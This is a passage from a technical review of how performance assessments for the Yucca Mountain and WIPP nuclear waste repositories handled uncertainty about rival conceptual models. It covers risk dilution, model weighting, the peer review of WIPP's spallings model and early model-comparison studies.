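0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 10² = 10.1

and the variance between their means is

0.9 × (1 − 5.9)² + 0.1 × (50 − 5.9)² = 216.1

The choice of model accounts for 216.1 of the total variance of 226.2, or about 96 percent. If the assessor learned the exact value of every input in both models, the variance would fall by only about 4 percent.

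An assessor who used only model A would see none of this. The highest dose in 300 runs would probably be a little under 2 millirem, and the site would appear to pass by a large margin.

| Weight on model B | Mean dose (millirem a year) | Chance of a dose above 15 | Share of variance from the choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.10 | 96% |
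| 0.3 | 15.7 | 0.30 | 94% |
| 1 | 50 | nearly 1 | 0 |

One remedy is to sample the choice of model like any other input, using a selection parameter that determines which of several rival models each run uses. In this example, the computer could draw a number between 0 and 1 and use model B whenever the number is below 0.1. In a Latin hypercube sample of 300, exactly 30 runs would use B. The 95th percentile of the results would be about 50 millirem, more than three times the limit, and anyone who looked at the full set of results would see the problem.

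This is the best reply to the critics. It shows that the first step of their argument describes how assessors have often worked, not a limit on Monte Carlo sampling. Some methods also account for uncertainty about future scenarios. In *Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model, Parameter, and Scenario Uncertainty*, Meyer, Ye and colleagues (2006) weighted predictions by the probability of each model and each scenario together.

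The remedy requires developing model B until it can run inside the whole-system calculation. If ten parts of the system each have two rival models, there are 1,024 combinations, and 300 runs will miss most of them. The assessor also has to give B a weight, and the verdict can depend on it. In the example, the site fails once B's weight exceeds 0.29. Experts and statistical methods can produce such weights, but few can do so precisely enough to justify choosing 0.25 over 0.3.

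The mean alone does not show the disagreement, as with the strong and weak waste in the hypothetical salt repository. A UK government project on risk assessment warned that a single expected value may obscure how much each kind of uncertainty contributes to it.

### When more uncertainty makes a site look safer

If the assessor starts with model B alone, the mean dose is 50 millirem and the site fails. A colleague then proposes model A, which nobody can rule out, and the assessor gives it a weight of 0.9. The mean dose falls to 5.9 millirem and the site passes. This is an example of risk dilution, in which the calculated mean risk falls because the assessor has admitted more uncertainty.

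The fall is sometimes justified. If good evidence supports a weight of 0.9 for A, then 5.9 is the right expected dose, and the assessor was wrong to rely on B. The fall is a problem when the weight reflects only the assessor's inability to exclude A, because ignorance then counts in the site's favour. Admitting a rival model can also raise the estimated risk. If the assessor had started with A and then admitted B, the mean dose would have risen from 1 to 5.9.

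Wide parameter ranges can also lower the calculated risk. NRC staff were concerned enough to examine this before the Department of Energy applied for its licence. Their own model of Yucca Mountain had 950 inputs, of which they sampled 330. Mohanty and Codell (2004) used this model in *Ramifications of Risk Measures in Implementing Quantitative Performance Assessment* to explore whether arbitrarily wide distributions for certain inputs could reduce the calculated risk.

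Uncertainty about timing dilutes the mean dose most severely. A 2002 report by SKI, then Sweden's nuclear power inspectorate, gives an extreme example. One container fails at a random time within 100,000 years and briefly causes a dose of 100 millirem a year. The assessor calculates the dose at 100-year intervals in 1,000 runs, and the dose peaks at a different date in each run. The mean dose at any date is only 0.1 millirem a year, although someone receives a dose at the rate of 100 millirem a year in every run.

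Mohanty and Codell explain that the NRC chose to limit the peak of the mean, the highest point of the mean dose curve, because it better represents the risk to an individual. In the Swedish example, a person who lives at a given date has a one in 1,000 chance of receiving the 100 millirem. Averaging the highest dose from each run instead gives 100 millirem, which is the dose the worst-affected generation should expect.

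Rival models often disagree about timing, and averaging their doses can then hide a failure. If two models of the hypothetical mountain each predict a brief peak of 20 millirem, one after 30 years and the other after 3,000, the equally weighted mean never rises above 10. The site meets a limit of 15 millirem on the mean dose, even though both models predict a peak above that limit.

Rice and Walton (2008), in *Factors Affecting Risk Predictions*, tested several risk measures in a numerical experiment. They treated one future as the truth, then made the model's inputs more biased or more uncertain and compared the predicted risk with the true risk. The peak of the mean was the least stable and least accurate measure, and it tended to underestimate the risk. The mean of the peaks did better, as did the total release over time, the kind of measure the EPA uses for WIPP. The experiment used a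 hypothetical site, so it does not show how large the effect was in the assessment of Yucca Mountain.

### Assuming the worst

An assessor could avoid dilution by using only model B, on the principle that the more pessimistic model allows for doubt about the others. In the example, this would protect the public if B is right, but it would also reject a site that the assessor thinks is 90 percent likely to give a dose of about 1 millirem. The SKI report argues against requiring every run to meet the limit for a similar reason, that such a rule would amount to replacing a realistic assessment with a worst-case assumption.

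Using pessimistic inputs in model A is no substitute for considering model B, as the EPA warned about bounding analyses. Even five standard deviations above A's mean, the dose is only 2.5 millirem. To bound the dose, the assessor must already have model B and know that it predicts higher doses.

It isn't always obvious which assumption is worse. Rice and Walton found that assumptions which look conservative can shift the predicted risk in directions the analyst did not intend. *Improving Site-Specific Radiological Performance Assessments* (Tauxe, Black and colleagues, 2013) describes assessments, mainly of shallow burial sites for low-level waste, in which analysts assumed the worst case both for groundwater and for gas rising to the surface. The two worst cases could not both happen, so the analysts counted some of the exposure twice. Tauxe and colleagues want models to be realistic and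 any caution to be applied when the decision is made, where people can see it.

A cautious assumption can still be useful if it remains cautious under every plausible model structure. If an assessor assumes that the rock offers no protection, it no longer matters whether water soaks through it or runs down cracks. But the assessment then relies entirely on the containers for protection, so doubts about the corrosion model matter more.

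### Good enough for a decision

Some defenders of performance assessment accept much of the criticism but deny that it matters. *Performance assessments of nuclear waste repositories* (Ewing and colleagues, 1999) presents the dispute as a dialogue between two "skeptics" and two "proponents". The skeptics granted that an assessment helps organize the scientific work, but held that conceptual uncertainties can be great enough to make the results trustworthy only over short periods. The whole purpose of a repository is long-term isolation. The proponents agreed that an assessment is not science in the sense of research into how nature works. They saw it as an engineering analysis that uses existing knowledge to support a public decision. They added that nearly all the scientific content enters during model building, and that simple but scientifically acceptable models can give a regulator useful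 and objective information.

The National Academies noted that debate in the American programme over how to reduce uncertainty had often overlooked "whether the uncertainty matters". A decision to open a site requires confidence that the dose is below the limit, not an accurate estimate of the dose.

In the worked example, this reply would work if model B gave 5 millirem instead of 50, with a proportionally smaller spread. The site would then pass under both models, even though they would disagree by a factor of five. With B at 50, the models lead to opposite decisions, so the uncertainty matters. The reply therefore depends on what the rival models predict, and an assessor who has not run them cannot use it.

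The consequences of a wrong decision also matter. Vesselinov (2008) proposed ranking rival models by the environmental risk they predict as well as by their probability, so that assessors still examine an unlikely model if it predicts serious consequences. In the example, B deserves more work than A even though the assessor considers B nine times less likely.

Ewing would still use dose estimates for perhaps a few thousand years. For longer periods, he would rely on an argument from the site's geology about where each radioactive element ends up. The National Academies were more confident in their report on standards for Yucca Mountain. They held that established methods should allow analysts to combine all the simulations into one estimated risk, though they acknowledged that many of the conceptual assumptions involve judgement. Ewing complained that the report never explained how anyone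 could evaluate the uncertainty over such long periods.

### What a probability on a model means

A weight of 0.1 on model B cannot strictly be the probability that B is true, because every model of a mountain leaves things out, which makes both A and B false. Reading the weight as a degree of belief does not help, because nobody believes that either model is exactly right.

One answer is to assign the probability to a weaker claim, that the model is adequate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call a model adequate if it can predict the relevant features of a system at the required precision. Newton's mechanics is false but adequate for predicting where an asteroid will go. B's 10 percent weight is then the probability that B predicts the dose accurately enough to compare it with the limit.

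This makes sense of a single weight, but it causes a difficulty when the assessor adds the weights up. The formulas for the mean and the variance need alternatives that exclude each other and have probabilities that sum to 1. Two models that predict 1.0 and 1.1 millirem can both be adequate. Assessors who ignore this can change the result just by counting models differently. If they give A and B equal weights, the mean dose is 25.5 millirem and the site fails. Two more models that are nearly identical to A, again with equal weights, bring it down to

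(1 + 1 + 1 + 50) ÷ 4 = 13.25

and the site passes, though nobody has learned anything about it. The assessor can avoid this by grouping similar models and giving the weight to the group.

In the example, models A and B differ so much that they cannot both be adequate, so their weights can be treated as probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities. But the weights sum to 1 only if one of the models must be adequate, and it is possible that neither is.

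### Models nobody has thought of

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the ground that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His range reflected only uncertainty about the numbers in a model without radioactive heating. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, so adding a parameter to select among alternative models could not have led him to the right one. Carrera and Pool note that all methods for evaluating conceptual uncertainty depend on the modeller's ability to propose alternatives.

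Ord and colleagues use Kelvin's case in a general argument about small probabilities. When a risk assessment reports the probability of a disaster, they argue, it really gives the probability on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. If F is the disaster and S means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(F) = P(F | S) × P(S) + P(F | not S) × P(not S)

An assessment might report a 10⁻⁹ probability of disaster based on an argument that has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. If a flaw would leave one chance in 1,000 of disaster, the total probability is slightly more than 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

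They regard the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty as too crude for estimating P(S), because it leaves out mistakes in arithmetic or code and failures of the underlying theory. They divide soundness into three parts instead:

P(S) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the theory is adequate, M means that the model is adequate, and C means that the calculations are correct. Sandia's repeat of the Yucca Mountain analyses mainly checked C.

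The evidence about how often arguments fail comes from fields far from geology. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1 or 2 percent of drug administrations, and describe a flaw in the safety argument for an American particle collider that two researchers noticed only after the collider had run for five years. The risk was still tiny under the corrected argument. These cases make a flaw rate of one in 1,000 plausible for a complicated assessment, and perhaps optimistic, but they don't provide a figure for a repository.

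For a repository, the effect of doubt about the model depends on which limit applies. Suppose a hypothetical assessment of WIPP finds a one-in-a-million chance of a release more than ten times the allowed amount. The EPA's limit for such a release is one in 1,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that the assessment's argument is flawed, and a 5 percent chance of such a release if it is, the probability rises to about 0.0005, which is 500 times the calculated value but still within the limit. If the 5 percent were 20 percent, the probability would be about 0.002 and the site would fail. The EPA's other limit allows a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the allowed amount, and a 1 percent chance of a flawed argument can add at most 0.01 to that probability.

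The Yucca Mountain rule limits a mean dose, so the size of an unexpected dose matters as well as its probability. If the assessor in the two-model example reserves 5 percent of the weight for models nobody has thought of, the mean stays below 15 millirem only if those models would give less than about 188 millirem on average. Nobody can calculate that average, so the assessor can only assume it is low enough.

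Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate probabilities, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported. But when the reported probability is extremely low, almost any correction raises it. They also respond to the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They answer that not dropping it might be equally disastrous, so the two doubts cancel. The comparison is less neat for nuclear waste but still applies, because leaving the waste in surface stores also has risks that people assess with imperfect models.

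A second argument can reduce the doubt if its faults are independent of the first one's. If each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Ewing's advice on barriers follows the same logic. In his example, the containers should last 5,000 years and the rule covers 2,000, but he would still require the site to meet the limit without the containers. However, if the calculation without containers depends on the same doubtful assumption about how water moves through the rock, an error in that assumption would undermine both arguments.

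## What the WIPP and Yucca Mountain assessments did with rival models

Including a rival model takes a lot of work. The projects' own documents show that assessors at Yucca Mountain usually settled on one model of each process before the whole-system calculation began. At WIPP, outside reviewers examined every conceptual model and at first rejected almost half.

### Yucca Mountain's internal review

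By 2000 the Department of Energy had completed an assessment to support a formal recommendation of Yucca Mountain. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal agency, held that such projections would be incomplete unless their uncertainty was meaningfully quantified. The project asked nine specialists, most of whom had not worked on the assessment, to review its supporting technical documents.

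In *Evaluation of Uncertainty Treatment in the Technical Documents Supporting TSPA-SR*, Rogers, Greenberg and colleagues (2001) split each model into its concept, equations, inputs and results, and traced how uncertainty in each part affected the dose calculation. They set out to be critical but found that the project generally handled parameter uncertainty well. For the rock's porosity, for example, modellers had generated 50 versions of the mountain that fitted the borehole data equally well, and used the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty. All 50 used the same statistical method and the same division of the rock into four units.

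The reviewers found the treatment of conceptual models weaker. The project had "only rarely" put rival models directly into a probabilistic calculation, and the only cases the reviewers identified were the studies of earthquake and volcanic hazard, in which panels of experts had weighted the alternatives. For most areas, the reviewers could not find a clear description of the conceptual model, the reasons for choosing it or the doubts about it.

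The Yucca Mountain assessment used rival models in at least one case. Rechard and colleagues describe two models of the groundwater below the water table. In one, water moves equally easily in every horizontal direction. In the other, it moves more easily in some directions than in others through the volcanic rock southeast of the repository. The assessors thought the two models equally likely and used both. Even so, the assessment used few rival models, given that it had more than 300 uncertain parameters and used 26 abstractions for its undisturbed future alone.

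Assessors had considered other rivals and dropped them for reasons that Rechard and colleagues list: measurements contradicted or failed to support the rival, there were too few data to build it, or the chosen model was more realistic or more pessimistic. Dropping a rival that contradicts the measurements is justified, but one dropped for lack of data may still be right.

Modellers of water seepage into the tunnels could treat the cracked rock as a continuous material with averaged properties or as a network of separate cracks. They described the network as "intuitively more appropriate for seepage predictions" but used the continuous model, largely because they lacked the data for a network. Rogers and colleagues thought this comparison was weaker than others in the project and wanted to know how the choice affected the models that depended on it. More drilling would have helped only to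 a limited extent, because only about 1 percent of the rock in the project's geological model lay within 150 metres of a borehole or tunnel.

### Carrying the pessimistic model forward

The project had two models of stress corrosion cracking, in which a metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. This cracking can open a waste container long before general rusting would. The assessors used only the more pessimistic model in the whole-system calculation. They made a similar choice about perched water, which collects on low-permeability layers of rock above the main water table.

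Rogers and colleagues present the cracking study as a good example, because the project had at least developed and compared two models. But they found that a reader of the main assessment might never learn that a second model existed. The spread of calculated doses did not include the difference between the models, so a reader could not tell how much of the dose came from deliberate caution.

Under project policy, analysts were to choose one defensible conceptual model, use probability distributions for parameters where they had enough data, and otherwise use conservative or bounding estimates. An outside peer review of an earlier assessment had recommended much the same. Rechard and colleagues write that the policy produced a mix of conservative and realistic inputs. Analysts sometimes assumed the worst without working out what difference it made. For instance, they assumed that no radioactive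 atoms stick to the walls of cracks, and they raised the flow of water into the tunnels by 55 percent to allow for rock falls and steel roof bolts.

WIPP's assessors were much more hostile to this approach. Helton and colleagues argued that an analysis full of conservative assumptions cannot help anyone decide which experiments to pay for, since it doesn't show which uncertainties affect the result most. Analysts also differ in how extreme they make such assumptions. In the experience of Helton and colleagues, analysts usually chose the pessimistic option when an assumption was poorly known, contrary to some critics' suspicion that assessors choose favourable assumptions to get a site approved. If analysts do have this habit, Yucca Mountain's calculated dose may well have been too high, but nobody could say by how much. Pessimistic assumptions also don't protect against a process that the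 analysts had not thought of.

### Three versions of the water flow

One of the most disputed questions about Yucca Mountain was how water moves from the surface down to the waste and on to the water table. The assessors calculated this flow in advance, using low, medium and high estimates of how much rain soaks into the ground. For each estimate, they adjusted the rock properties in the model until its results matched the measurements, then computed a flow field, which is a map of how much water moves through each part of the mountain. They repeated this for each climate they expected.

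The dose calculation therefore represented all the project's uncertainty about this flow with three calibrated sets of flow fields. Rogers and colleagues remark that a reviewer of the main document would find this "quite difficult" to discover. Although the 300 runs could sample hundreds of other inputs, in any given climate each run had to use one of these three sets. The sets differed in rainfall and calibrated values but used the same basic account of how water divides between pores and cracks.

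Calibration also narrows the differences between the three versions. If more rain enters the model, the modeller adjusts the rock properties until the results match the same measurements again. If the model's structure is wrong, all three versions can share the error.

The project did compare different computer programs. Two of them, NUFT and TOUGH2, simulated experiments in which engineers heated the rock underground, and gave practically the same results when they used the same conceptual model and inputs. Rogers and colleagues praise this comparison, and the agreement is good evidence that the programs solve their equations correctly. The comparison could not test the conceptual model, because both programs used the same one.

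Some parameters contained hidden assumptions about structure. The rock at Yucca Mountain contains cavities, so an analyst calculating how well it conducts heat must first decide how the cavities affect heat flow. The result is a single number with a range around it. Rogers and colleagues warn that if the analyst then examines only the statistics of that number, the uncertainty from how people conceived the process is "lost to view".

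The reviewers also described a harder problem, in which the project had little confidence in its model but no convincing rival to it. The containers were to have an outer layer of Alloy 22, a nickel alloy that resists corrosion because a thin film forms on its surface. Scientists were still studying whether such a film stays stable over very long periods. The project generally dealt with such doubts by using conservative models as bounds. Rogers and colleagues recommended a workshop on conceptual model uncertainty with outside experts.

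### How a rival model could get in

Before the department applied for a licence, it made a series of agreements with the NRC about what it still had to show. In agreement TSPAI 4.01, it promised to document how it would bring alternative conceptual models into the assessment. Its method had to ensure that their representation "does not result in an underestimation of risk" and make clear what effect the alternatives might have. The department was to describe the method in fiscal year 2002 and the results in 2003.

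The guidelines that Rechard and colleagues completed in April 2002 gave the decisions mainly to two people. One is the subject matter expert, who knows the process in question, such as corrosion. The other, the abstraction team lead, works for the department that runs the whole-system model and deals with rival models from every area. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The expert looks for rival models and keeps those that differ significantly from the existing model, agree with the data and current science, and are reasonable.
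2. The lead supplies a list of the parameters that mattered most in earlier assessments. The team develops rivals only in areas where such key parameters occur.
3. The expert and a modeller turn each remaining rival into equations and compare its results with those of the existing component. If they are similar, the work stops there.
4. If the results differ, the expert estimates how much confidence each model deserves and describes any controversy about it.
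5. The lead finds out whether the rival changes the results of the whole-system calculation, and if it does, decides how to represent it.

When a rival model matters and scientists generally accept it as reasonable, the analyst uses a selection parameter whose distribution reflects the expert's confidence in each model. The analyst must also check for risk dilution.

If a rival model is controversial, the analyst may run the whole assessment separately with each model and report all the results. The lead may instead keep the existing model and add only the most pessimistic alternative, after checking that it is pessimistic when run with the rest of the assessment.

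The advantage of separate runs is that they show when the verdict depends on the choice of model. In the two-model example, a selection parameter produces a mean of 5.9 millirem a year and the site passes, whereas separate runs would report 1 and 50. But the licensing rule compares a single mean dose with the limit, and the guidelines' instructions on separate runs do not specify which mean to use. The procedure also tends to keep the most disputed models out of the combined calculation, which is understandable because experts who disagree about a model are unlikely to agree on its weight. As a result, the mean dose mostly reflects uncertainties that were not in dispute.

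### The filters before the calculation

Most rival models would be filtered out before they were given a selection parameter. Some filtering is unavoidable because the number of possible combinations of rival models grows so quickly. Rechard and colleagues call this number "onerous" and note that the project would have to develop criteria for omitting some combinations. The filters they did specify also have weaknesses.

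The definition of "reasonable" comes from a regulatory guide for nuclear power plants, where it implies some precedent, such as use by other analysts, as well as a physical basis. The guide does not require an exhaustive search. This works quite well for reactors because many groups have modelled the same kinds of accident for decades. A repository in dry volcanic rock has far fewer precedents, and a new idea has none. The proposal that water flows inward towards the warm waste, published six years later by consultants to the county, had a clear physical basis, but it might have been hard to show that other analysts used it.

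Screening by key parameters has a different problem, because whether a parameter matters depends on the other models in the assessment. In the invented mountain, water takes about 3,000 years to soak through the rock or 30 years to run down the cracks. If the containers in the existing assessment last 100,000 years, the permeability of the rock hardly affects when the first dose arrives, so it isn't a key parameter and nobody develops the crack model.

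Now suppose new tests show that some containers fail within a century, and that they hold an element with a half-life of 300 years. If the element spends 3,000 years in the rock, 99.9 percent of it decays, but in the 30 years of the crack model only about 7 percent does. The crack model is now very important, but the team screened it out when the containers still looked sound. The guidelines call for the team to consider how several rival models might act together, but it can do this only for rivals still on the list.

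### When the expert finds only one model

The guidelines treat uncertainty from alternative models as "not significant" if the expert judges that only one conceptual model is consistent with all the information, provided that this model carries the important parameter uncertainty forward. The expert must justify the judgement in writing but may reach it qualitatively.

There are practical reasons for the rule. Assessors can only run models that exist, and sometimes the data are consistent with only one explanation. Without a rule like this, experts would have to invent weak alternatives for every well-understood process.

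But the rule treats model uncertainty as absent when no rival model is known. Lord Kelvin had only one model of the cooling Earth, so he could have satisfied the rule by sampling the Earth's thermal properties. The rule also turns a strong opinion into a certainty. Suppose the expert in the two-model example is 90 percent sure that the data rule out model B. A selection parameter would give B the remaining 10 percent of the weight, so the calculated chance of a dose above the limit would be one in ten. If the expert instead reports that only model A is consistent with the evidence, B's weight and the calculated chance both fall to zero.

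An expert who wants to include a model can appeal to a manager if the lead refuses. The appeal procedure does not cover someone outside the team who thinks the expert has overlooked a model.

### Hot water from below

In the late 1980s Jerry Szymanski, a geologist at the Department of Energy, proposed the best-known outsider's model of Yucca Mountain. He argued that earthquakes had repeatedly forced hot groundwater up through the mountain's fractures and could do so again. This would flood the repository, which depends on staying dry, and make the site unusable. His evidence included veins of calcite and opal near the surface, which rising water might have left behind.

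A National Research Council panel concluded in 1992 that the evidence did not support the idea. The panel thought that rainwater moving down through the soil explained the deposits better. Other researchers later studied tiny pockets of fluid trapped in the crystals and found signs of warm water, but it dated from millions of years ago.

Szymanski's model would easily have met the requirement to be significantly different, and it had a physical mechanism. But it was inconsistent with the data, and an expert could fairly have left it out on that evidence. Screening by key parameters would have been a poor way to find the model, because in an assessment where the water table always stays far below the tunnels, varying the inputs cannot show that flooding matters.

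Leaving the hypothesis out of the calculation also requires more than showing that it is probably wrong. The licensing rule's threshold for dropping a class of events, one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, amounts to a rate of about 10⁻⁸ a year. Suppose geologists could show that no hot water had risen for two million years, and that such events strike at random at a steady rate λ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of so long a quiet period satisfies

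exp(−λ × 2,000,000) = 0.05

so λ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Over 10,000 years that allows a chance of about 1.5 percent, which is 150 times the threshold. To reach the threshold from the quiet record alone, geologists would need about 300 million years of it, and the rock of Yucca Mountain is only about 13 million years old.

The case against upwelling must therefore rely on physics as well as the record. For example, if the old warm water was heated by volcanic activity that has since died away, the rate of upwelling has not been steady and the chance of it today is much lower. This is a good argument, but it relies on one conceptual model to reject another.

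### What the 2008 application did

The licence application followed six years after the guidelines. In its safety analysis report, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the chapter on the groundwater beneath the repository has examples of several ways to treat rival models.

The two earlier models of flow direction had become different values of one parameter, horizontal anisotropy, which is how much more easily water moves in one horizontal direction than in another. The application shows simulated groundwater paths for different values of it. If the ratio of the two permeabilities is 1, the rock is equally permeable in every horizontal direction, as in one of the earlier models. Other ratios give versions of the second model. Using a parameter instead of choosing between models works well here because the real ratio could easily lie in between. It would work less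 well for inward and outward flow at a waste container.

The department compared another possibility, a zone of high permeability, directly with the median case. For each model, it calculated how quickly a dissolved radioactive element that does not stick to rock would arrive downstream. Like the comparison in the third step of the guidelines, this one is confined to a single component. It can show whether the rival model changes arrival times at the edge of that component, but not, by itself, the effect on the dose.

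The high water levels north of the mountain can also be interpreted in more than one way. The application includes a map of the water table drawn on the assumption that this water is perched above the main body of groundwater.

The chapter also has an index that matches its parts to the licensing rule. For groundwater flow, the index lists the conceptual description and the detailed model under the clause on alternative conceptual models, but not the abstraction, which is the simplified version for the whole-system calculation. This suggests that the department had largely dealt with rival flow models before it made the abstraction, much as in 2001. For radionuclide transport in groundwater, the index lists the abstraction under that clause as well.

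In October 2014 the NRC's staff published the volume of their safety evaluation that covers the period after closure. They found that the Yucca Mountain assessment met the commission's requirements for performance assessments, including that it consider alternative conceptual models. The rule did not require the staff to check that every plausible rival model had a weight in the mean dose.

### WIPP's outside reviewers

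The groundwater chapter of the Yucca Mountain application states that no formal peer reviews directly supported the development of its models. For WIPP, the EPA's 1996 criteria required the Department of Energy to submit its conceptual models to independent peer review. The department also had to describe the plausible alternatives it had seriously considered and explain why it had not used them.

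Six reviewers from different disciplines began work at Sandia in April 1996. In July they reported on 24 conceptual models and judged 13 adequate and 11 inadequate. The department included the report in its certification application that October. It also gathered more information and changed some of the models. By December the panel had accepted nine of the eleven, but in January 1997 it again rejected the other two (Wilson, Porter and colleagues, 1997, *Conceptual Models Third Supplementary Peer Review Report*).

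One of the two models concerned the chemistry of the repository, in particular whether the magnesium oxide around the waste would absorb carbon dioxide as planned. The panel accepted this model in April 1997 after the department supplied more evidence.

The other was the spallings model. Spallings can occur when the gas in the sealed repository is at higher pressure than the mud at the bottom of a new borehole. The panel found that the department's model left out or misrepresented critical parts of this process. It also judged the supporting evidence too incomplete, or too far removed from conditions at WIPP, to show that either the model or its results were conservative.

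The department asked only whether the volumes of waste in the application were reasonable, regardless of the faults in the model that had produced them, and did not bring the panel a better model.

To answer it, the department made imitation waste from iron, glass, soil, salt, concrete and decayed paper and plastic. Technicians mixed it with brine, squeezed it to the pressures expected underground and measured its strength. Dried samples were about twice as strong as wet ones. The department argued that the lowest strength values were unlikely to apply when gas pressure was high, because the reactions that produce the gas also use up the brine and leave the waste dry.

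Its analysts then calculated the spalling in new ways. Their main method modelled the growth of a cavity in the waste as gas escaped, and predicted at most 0.25 cubic metres of spalled material, even when the gas pressure equalled the weight of the rock above. A simpler method gave similar gas pressures and flows, and a more detailed numerical one gave lower flows. The panel roughly estimated that the volume would rise to 0.9 cubic metres if the waste's strength were only half the department's lower value for dry waste.

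The panel also looked for a real-world analogue and found one in coal gas wells. Gas companies sometimes release pressure suddenly in a well to make the surrounding coal collapse into the hole, which increases the flow of gas. The cavity eventually stops growing, even after many pulses, whereas a borehole into WIPP would produce only one. Wilson and colleagues considered this a highly plausible analogue, though it leaves out some processes, such as escaping gas wearing away the waste.

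The spallings model was found inadequate, but the volumes in the application were considered reasonable and might be too high. The EPA agreed that the model was inadequate but accepted its results, according to Yew, Hanson and Teufel (2003) in *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Spallings Conceptual Model Peer Review Report*.

This is easy to defend, although it looks odd, because the regulator had to decide whether releases would stay below a limit, and a model that exaggerates them can support that decision even if it describes the process badly. The panel had also compared the model with calculations that had a different structure, as critics of performance assessment ask. Those calculations were not entirely independent of the analogue, however, because the cavity growth method used the same physical principles as the published model of coal wells. The coal analogue therefore supports the method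 mainly because that model had agreed well with real wells. The panel also noted that nobody seemed to have tested the gas flow equations in experiments with such sudden pressure changes, and it advised the department to do so before using them in a new model.

The EPA (1998) certified the site subject to four conditions, which concerned the seals between groups of disposal rooms, quality assurance, the checking of waste before shipment, and the markers and records meant to warn future generations. None required a new model of spallings.

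### Changes since certification

The department developed a replacement anyway. The new model simulated the mixture of gas, mud and waste moving up the borehole and calculated how the waste breaks up and begins to flow. Three new reviewers assessed it in October 2003 and found it generally sound. By then WIPP had been accepting waste for more than four years, based on an assessment that included the rejected model.

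The new model was ready for WIPP's first recertification. The department must apply every five years to show that the site still complies. The EPA approved its applications in 2006, 2010 and 2017 (EPA, 2017), and again in 2022.

Calculated releases rose over the first ten years or so. *Observations From The Certification And Oversight Of The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* attributes the rise mainly to changes in parameter values. This is some evidence against the view that model structure always matters most, since changing the parameters affected the results more than changing the models did. But it covers only the changes that assessors made, and an unnoticed structural error would have affected every assessment in the series.

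The procedure also has a limited purpose. In its 2010 decision, *Recertification Decisions*, EPA explained that it was evaluating changes at WIPP, not reconsidering whether the site should have opened. But it does consider public comments along with its own technical analyses, so outsiders can regularly present rival models. At Yucca Mountain, the licensing hearing was meant to provide that opportunity.

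## Calculations that swap one conceptual model for another

The calculations that regulators judged included few rival models. In a handful of other studies, mostly from the early 1990s, researchers applied different models to the same site and compared the results. These comparisons give the most direct measure of how much a model's structure affects the results, at least for the models they chose to compare.

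### Six models of a hypothetical site

David Gallegos of Sandia wrote in *Preliminary assessment of the impact of conceptual model uncertainty on site performance* that by 1990 analysts had worked mostly on uncertainty about data and parameters and had no systematic way to deal with uncertainty about the conceptual model. The NRC was paying Sandia to develop methods for assessing repositories in different kinds of rock. For this work, Gallegos described a hypothetical repository in *Conceptualization of a hypothetical high-level nuclear waste repository site*, set in fractured tuff above the water table at a site much like Yucca Mountain.

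The main experiment followed in 1992, when Gallegos's *An investigation of the impact of conceptual model uncertainty* used six models of the imaginary site that differed only in their fundamental assumptions. Each treated the rock as a single vertical column. For each model, Gallegos simulated groundwater flow and the movement of radioactive atoms, then drew an exceedance curve for the total amount that reached the water table.

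All six models used the same equations, numerical methods, data and parameter ranges, and none included future events such as earthquakes. Differences between their curves therefore came mainly from the conceptual assumptions, which Gallegos found could significantly affect how well the site seemed to perform. Although each curve included parameter uncertainty, an analyst who had drawn only one would have missed this effect.

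Using the same parameter ranges in every model makes the comparison clean but somewhat artificial, because analysts normally fit each model to the measurements separately. The EPA's *Uncertainty and the “Sharpness” of the Performance Assessment Tool* (2008) notes that a different conception of a site may require different parameter values.

The invented mountain from earlier shows why this matters. With 10 millimetres of water a year, the soaking model gave a travel time of 3,000 years and the crack model gave 30. Suppose geologists then date the water at the bottom of the rock and find that it fell as rain 3,000 years ago. The soaking model already fits. The crack model fits only if the flow is a hundred times smaller:

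t = 300 m × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 m per year = 3,000 years

The two models now give the same travel time, but the amounts of water they predict will pass through the repository differ by a factor of 100. Keeping the flow at 10 millimetres in both models would have produced a large difference in travel time and none in the amount of water. Fixing parameters can therefore exaggerate the differences between models in quantities that the data constrain, and hide the differences in others.

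Water in a one-dimensional column can only move up or down, so none of the six could represent water that runs sideways along a sloping layer of rock and misses part of the repository. The calculation also stopped at the water table, so it left out dilution in the groundwater and transport to a well.

### Soaking and weeps at Yucca Mountain

Barnard, Wilson and colleagues (1992) also used two models of water flow in *TSPA 1991*, Sandia's first full probabilistic assessment of the real mountain. They gave incomplete site data as the reason and reported an exceedance curve for each model.

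In the composite-porosity model, water moves easily between the rock's pores and its cracks. The pores draw water out of the cracks, so the cracks carry much of the flow only when the surrounding rock is nearly saturated. In the weeps model, water runs down a limited number of cracks, called "weeps", and does not soak into the rock beside them. Most of the repository stays dry, but a container under a weep gets a lot of water.

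*Progression of performance assessment modeling for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Wilson and Sevougian, 2014) describes the 1991 calculation, which followed nine radioactive isotopes from the containers down through six columns of rock to the water table, then sideways to a boundary five kilometres away. The analysts added up the releases over 10,000 years, using Latin hypercube samples of either 300 or 1,000 sets of inputs. Both versions used the same model of the groundwater below the water table. But the analysts had to adapt the model of how waste leaves the containers to work with weeps, and the weeps model needed parameters of its own. The swap was therefore less clean than Gallegos's, though closer to what an assessor has to do in practice.

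The choice between the two models mattered less for the total release because most of that release was gas. Some of the carbon in spent fuel is radioactive carbon-14, which can escape from a failed container as carbon dioxide and rise through the dry rock to the surface. Rechard and colleagues report that these gas releases were far larger than the groundwater releases. The water model still affected the gas releases indirectly, because it helped determine when containers failed.

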